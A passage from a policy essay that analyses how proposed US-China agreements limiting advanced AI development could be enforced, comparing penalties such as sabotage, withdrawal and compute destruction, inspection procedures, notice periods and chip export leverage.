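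Suppose instead that the danger is the same however many countries are building, so that p₁ and p₂ are equal. With Gan's other values, cheating stops being attractive when the risk passes 0.34, but the threat to restart stays credible up to 0.70. The threat then fails only at levels of danger where cheating is already unattractive. An exit threat works worst for a technology that is fairly safe for one country to develop alone but very dangerous in a race.

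In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries bear the full cost of a possible catastrophe whether one or both of them speed up AI development. Cooperation becomes stable once this cost exceeds what a country expects to gain by speeding up alone. They note that the game would change if two countries racing were more dangerous than one racing alone.

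*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same assumption and concludes that, strictly speaking, a treaty needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel the expected benefit of racing.

How much governments value dominance matters just as much. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. In Gan's example, strategic control is worth four times as much as survival without it. With the other values unchanged, a breakout is no longer tempting if control is worth less than 2, and the threat to restart is credible only if control is worth more than about 2.7. A country that values control at 2.3 would be tempted to cheat but would not restart a race to punish a rival that cheated.

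Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain a race. Once a race is under way, a country that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so a larger shared catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If this is right, an enforcer would restart development however dangerous the technology was, which would make its threat believable but the new race very hard to stop.

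The assumption that a lone developer faces the same danger as two racing ones is probably too simple. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model overstates how much danger discourages cheating, because a country with a large enough lead could use some of it to make its AI safer. But a covert programme would have reasons to hurry, since every month would give the other side more time to find it. It also could not easily ask outside experts to check its work. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, but a government that is confident it can build the technology safely by itself will be tempted to cheat even if it agrees that a race would be disastrous.

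## What penalties do proposed AI agreements contain, and would they be carried out?

A government that thinks it could build advanced AI safely by itself will look closely at what the other parties to an agreement could do if they caught it breaking the terms. The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, so for now the penalties exist only in proposals.

### What governments have agreed so far

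After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that it ended without a formal AI agreement.

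Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to warn each other promptly of serious incidents involving their AI models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel for these warnings, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks.

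Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they thought "at least minimum guardrails" were good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

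Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever they like.

### Four proposed penalties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the most severe penalties. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI, about a quarter of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A violator would first face closer monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, other parties could use sabotage or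 military force against the hardware.

Finke also considers a cap on the computation used for training, but assumes the parties cannot shut down each other's AI. A violator would mainly lose its reputation, and the other parties could withdraw after four months' notice. Finke adds that reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with the rest, which is uncertain. A government that expects a breakthrough to end its need for trade partners has little reason to fear losing its reputation.

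The third proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make AI research public and keep building data centres. Each can destroy the other's computing capacity if it is willing to lose its own, which the project calls mutually assured compute destruction.

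In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that needs no agreement. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

| Proposal | Who decides that there is a violation | Harshest penalty | Cost to the enforcer |
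|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | An executive council, or any party with credible evidence | Force against AI hardware | Possibly a war |
| Finke | Each party, when it decides whether to leave | Withdrawal | A new race |
| Plan A | Each of the two powers | Destruction of computing capacity | Its own computing capacity |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each rival | Sabotage | Retaliation, if the violator finds out who did it |

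### Who decides that a party has cheated?

The MIRI draft has the most detailed procedure. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the executive council for an inspection. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and inspectors can make up to 20 such visits a year to each country. A dispute could reach an inspection in about a week if the council acted at once. Under the 2015 Iran deal, sanctions could take about nine weeks to return after a complaint.

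But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution against itself.

The draft addresses this in two ways. First, each of the two countries runs its own verification effort and receives everything the agreement's technical body learns. Second, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence can act against the project without the council's approval. That party must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

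Under the draft, a violator can't veto its punishment, but a state could use force on mistaken evidence, as the United States did in Iraq. The draft asks the other parties not to retaliate against a justified attack. A nuclear-armed government that had just lost a data centre to such an attack would probably not consider itself bound by that request.

The draft makes some violations easy to establish. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A warehouse with a thousand undeclared chips would be a violation whatever they were used for, so the parties wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous the software was.

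Plan A leaves much more to argue about. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators think it should be banned, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the plan is only half an agreement. The plan explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but has no procedure for settling disputes before either country does so. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to sign such a deal. It suggests that the procedure is probably missing because any version that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

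One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The author thought open research and the threat of destruction would still be a big improvement on the present, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose.

The reply reasonably defends having some deal rather than none, but it doesn't address the effect on deterrence. If nobody has defined a violation, both sides can choose an interpretation that avoids a damaging penalty. One possible remedy would adapt the World Trade Organization's rule on retaliation. A finding by the agreement's technical experts would stand unless both governments rejected it, so neither could block a finding against itself. The two governments might accept this for small penalties, but they are unlikely to accept it for the destruction of their data centres.

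### Would the enforcer pay the price?

The enforcer would lose more by carrying out Plan A's main threat as time passed. Under the earlier calculation for preventive attacks, the enforcer acts if the chance of a covert programme, multiplied by what the enforcer would lose if the programme succeeded (N), exceeds what it would lose by acting.

Suppose N, the value to the enforcer of acting against a real violation, is 50. In the first year of the deal, the enforcer would lose 5 by giving up its new data centres, so it would act if it was more than 10 per cent sure of a violation. Ten years later, its hospitals, banks and factories depend on those data centres, so it would lose 40 by giving them up and would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. If the loss rose above 50, it would not act even with proof.

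In the discussion after the essay, its author added that one country may depend less on AI than the other, and so would lose less if both countries' computing were destroyed. That country might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage, or an erratic president might do so for no good reason. A country that fears this is less sure that complying will keep it safe.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Radar can tell a government that missiles are coming, but the essay's author wrote in the same discussion that a warning about AI would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another.

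Smaller steps would make the threat easier to believe. The two powers could agree that the enforcer may switch off one data centre for every week that a violation continues, and that the violator may switch off one in return. The enforcer would lose little at each step, and the violator could stop the process by complying.

There is still a good reason for the larger threat. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. This could make the deal worse than doing nothing for someone who puts the risk of extinction from a race today at 10 per cent, though it matters little to someone who thinks such a race would almost certainly end in extinction. Destroying the computing capacity that the two countries had added during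 the deal would remove the danger.

The threat is better suited to an open violation than to a covert programme. Suppose the enforcer had the equivalent of 5 million chips when the deal began and 100 million when it broke down, while the violator has hidden 1 million. The hidden chips would survive the destruction because the enforcer doesn't know where they are. Carrying out the threat would make them more valuable, because the enforcer's capacity would fall back to 5 million and they would go from 1 per cent of it to 20 per cent.

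Sabotage has the opposite problem to Plan A's penalty because it may harm the enforcer too little. If sabotage meant a loss of only 1 for the enforcer, and N is again 50, the enforcer would act on any suspicion above 2 per cent. The threat would be very believable, but at that threshold almost all the targets could be innocent. Without a treaty, governments would also have no agreed line between an ordinary AI project and a bid for dominance. A government that expected sabotage either way would have little reason to hold back, and might try harder to hide its work.

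Threats of force are most believable against smaller countries. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country's project, that country could expect protection from neither. But an attack by one of the two on the other could start a war that neither would survive. The MIRI draft spells out the threat so that nobody misjudges it, which is probably right, but this does not make the threat less dangerous to carry out.

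### Would the penalty come in time?

Finke's four months' notice is meant to keep the parties ahead of an outsider that starts building a data centre. Four months would be ample for a site drawing a gigawatt of power, since the fastest plan for building one that size takes 12 months.

Four months' notice is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, but long for an enforcer that has just discovered a covert programme. In Gan's model, an agreement enforced by a threat to resume AI development fails after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart. If a notice period has the same effect as a slow restart, the model implies that an agreement with four months' notice would fail after roughly four months, and that twelve months' notice would leave no response window even on the first day.

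The law on material breach doesn't help much, since it also normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. An agreement that depends on exit threats could include its own exception. Parties could suspend the relevant limits within days of a violation defined in the agreement, but would have to give long notice to leave for any other reason.

The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and it does not provide for threats of withdrawal as a means of enforcement. During that time, the departing country must hand over its AI chips and the equipment it uses to make them, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other members may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence. The draft cites the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for punishing a state that has left a treaty.

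The rule stops a violator from escaping by withdrawing, but it also applies to a country that withdraws in protest at another country's cheating. That country would lose its chips while the cheater kept whatever it had hidden. Parties to this agreement could therefore respond to a violation only with sanctions or force.

It's also hard to see who would collect the chips of a great power that had decided to leave. MIRI's researchers accept that the consequences did not stop North Korea, and suggest some stronger options:

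- The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips.
- Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Countries could put their most important data centres on the territory of third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

These options would make the penalty almost immediate, but a government would need great confidence in its rivals or great fear of AI to accept any of them.

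### How much leverage is left in chips?

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it would have less left to withhold as a penalty for violating an AI agreement. Cutting off chips otherwise seems a natural penalty, because advanced AI needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy is the second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

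US chip controls on China are not a sanction threat, because the United States has not said what China could do to avoid them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American officials left chip controls out of their September proposal. Bessent says that American companies have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the controls are meant to preserve that lead, China has no reason to expect the United States to lift them in return for good behaviour.

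The United States also has less left to threaten China with. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Losing access to a chip it hardly buys would not hurt China much. A ban on all chipmaking equipment and spare parts would hurt more, but it would also give China another reason to make its own.

A chip embargo would work slowly, too. Suppose a violator's computing power doubles every six months, entirely through imported chips, until an embargo stops all imports. The violator keeps the chips it has, so six months later it has half the computing power it would otherwise have had. If quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, its research would then be about 30 per cent slower than without the embargo. That might lengthen the response window a little, but it would not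 stop a programme that was close to success.

China could also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. As Wu notes, this cut supplies to the United States and other countries. The two governments were still arguing about those supplies in November 2026, while trying to preserve a trade truce and agree on tariff cuts covering about $60 billion of goods. An American president who wanted to punish an AI violation would have to risk the rare earth supplies, the truce and the tariff cuts.

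The existing restrictions could be more useful as something to trade. The United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on AI that inspectors can verify, and restore them if China cheated. But China would keep any chips it had already bought, and more chips would leave less time to respond to a violation.

Rented computing power avoids much of this problem. If Chinese companies rented chips in a third country, the owner could cut them off within hours, and they could not stockpile computing power in advance. They would also have something to lose as soon as they began renting. But the United States has just restricted this kind of access, and China would be wary of depending on a service that its rival could switch off over an unrelated dispute.

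Smaller countries are much easier to threaten. The MIRI draft's export controls mainly target states outside the agreement. If the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries all refused to supply such a state, it would probably have no other supplier.

### Would China join, and would it cheat?

A common objection to any such deal is that China would cheat. The MIRI draft requires the parties to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because each country will assume that the other is hiding chips.

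Plan A relies on open research and monitored data centres to expose cheating, and on the size of the lawful AI industry to make a covert programme less decisive. The essay puts the plan's highest cap on monitored computing at the equivalent of a hundred billion H100s. A covert programme with 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with even one per cent of that.

Size is only a partial answer, because a covert programme could ignore the restrictions on legal data centres. Open research could also help such a programme. In the 2031 episode, people worry that the Chinese company's discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects, since everyone can read about it.

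In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter proposed restricting research to vetted scientists, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it in secret. If research is open, companies and researchers everywhere can at least notice a dangerous idea and prepare for it.

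If AI training keeps getting more efficient, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a hidden cluster could do after four years what would have taken one 81 times as large at the start. The draft would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. Plan A also tries to slow this research but doesn't stop scientists from sharing their findings.

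The essay also questions whether China would see a need for a deal. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the essay puts the American lead in AI at only about eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. If the Chinese government is confident that it won't lose, it might not accept some of the most intrusive inspections in history.

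The plan's author conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. That may be true, but China's catching up would also make the deal harder to enforce, because the response window is shortest when the two countries are nearly level. The best time to sign an enforceable agreement may be while one country is clearly ahead, but that country then has the least interest in signing.

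### Can the leading country promise to hold back?

China would also need to believe that the United States would keep its commitments, and the new chip restrictions and Trump's remarks on regulation give it reason to doubt that. An American president cannot bind the next one. In 2018, Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal that the Obama administration had negotiated with Iran.

The 2026 proposals try to replace promises with physical arrangements. If China held a switch that could disable American chips, the switch would still be there after a US election, and a new president could only remove it openly. In Fearon's terms, the leading country would be tying its hands. It could also sink costs by publishing its research methods, which it couldn't later take back. According to the plan, open research would let more companies in more countries build advanced AI, so the leader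 would be giving up part of its lead.

Publishing its methods would be strong evidence that the leader meant to hold back, but would weaken its threat to withdraw. A leader that has given away its methods can no longer restart its programme and expect to stay ahead, so it would have to rely on destroying computing capacity instead. A country that wants to keep its exit threat should therefore be careful about how much it publishes. It might let inspectors into its data centres to confirm that it was not training new models, without revealing how it had trained the old ones.

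Even if the United States and China could restrain each other, other countries would have little leverage over them. One participant in the discussion of Plan A argued that the two powers could agree to drop the parts that protect everyone else, such as the rules that keep some conversations with AI private. The plan's author accepted that they might adopt a more authoritarian version, but thought the alternatives were open to the same objection. Other countries have no comparable threat to make, though they could gain some leverage by hosting some of the two powers' data centres or by supplying equipment they need to make chips.

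Countries could start with smaller promises. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, people had more confidence in a strong country's restraint if it had kept an earlier deal. The MIRI draft describes a gradual path from joint declarations to secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel announced in September is an early step of this kind. Advance notice would be a useful next step, because if a country failed to announce a run and others later discovered it, they could withhold their own announcements and lose almost nothing.
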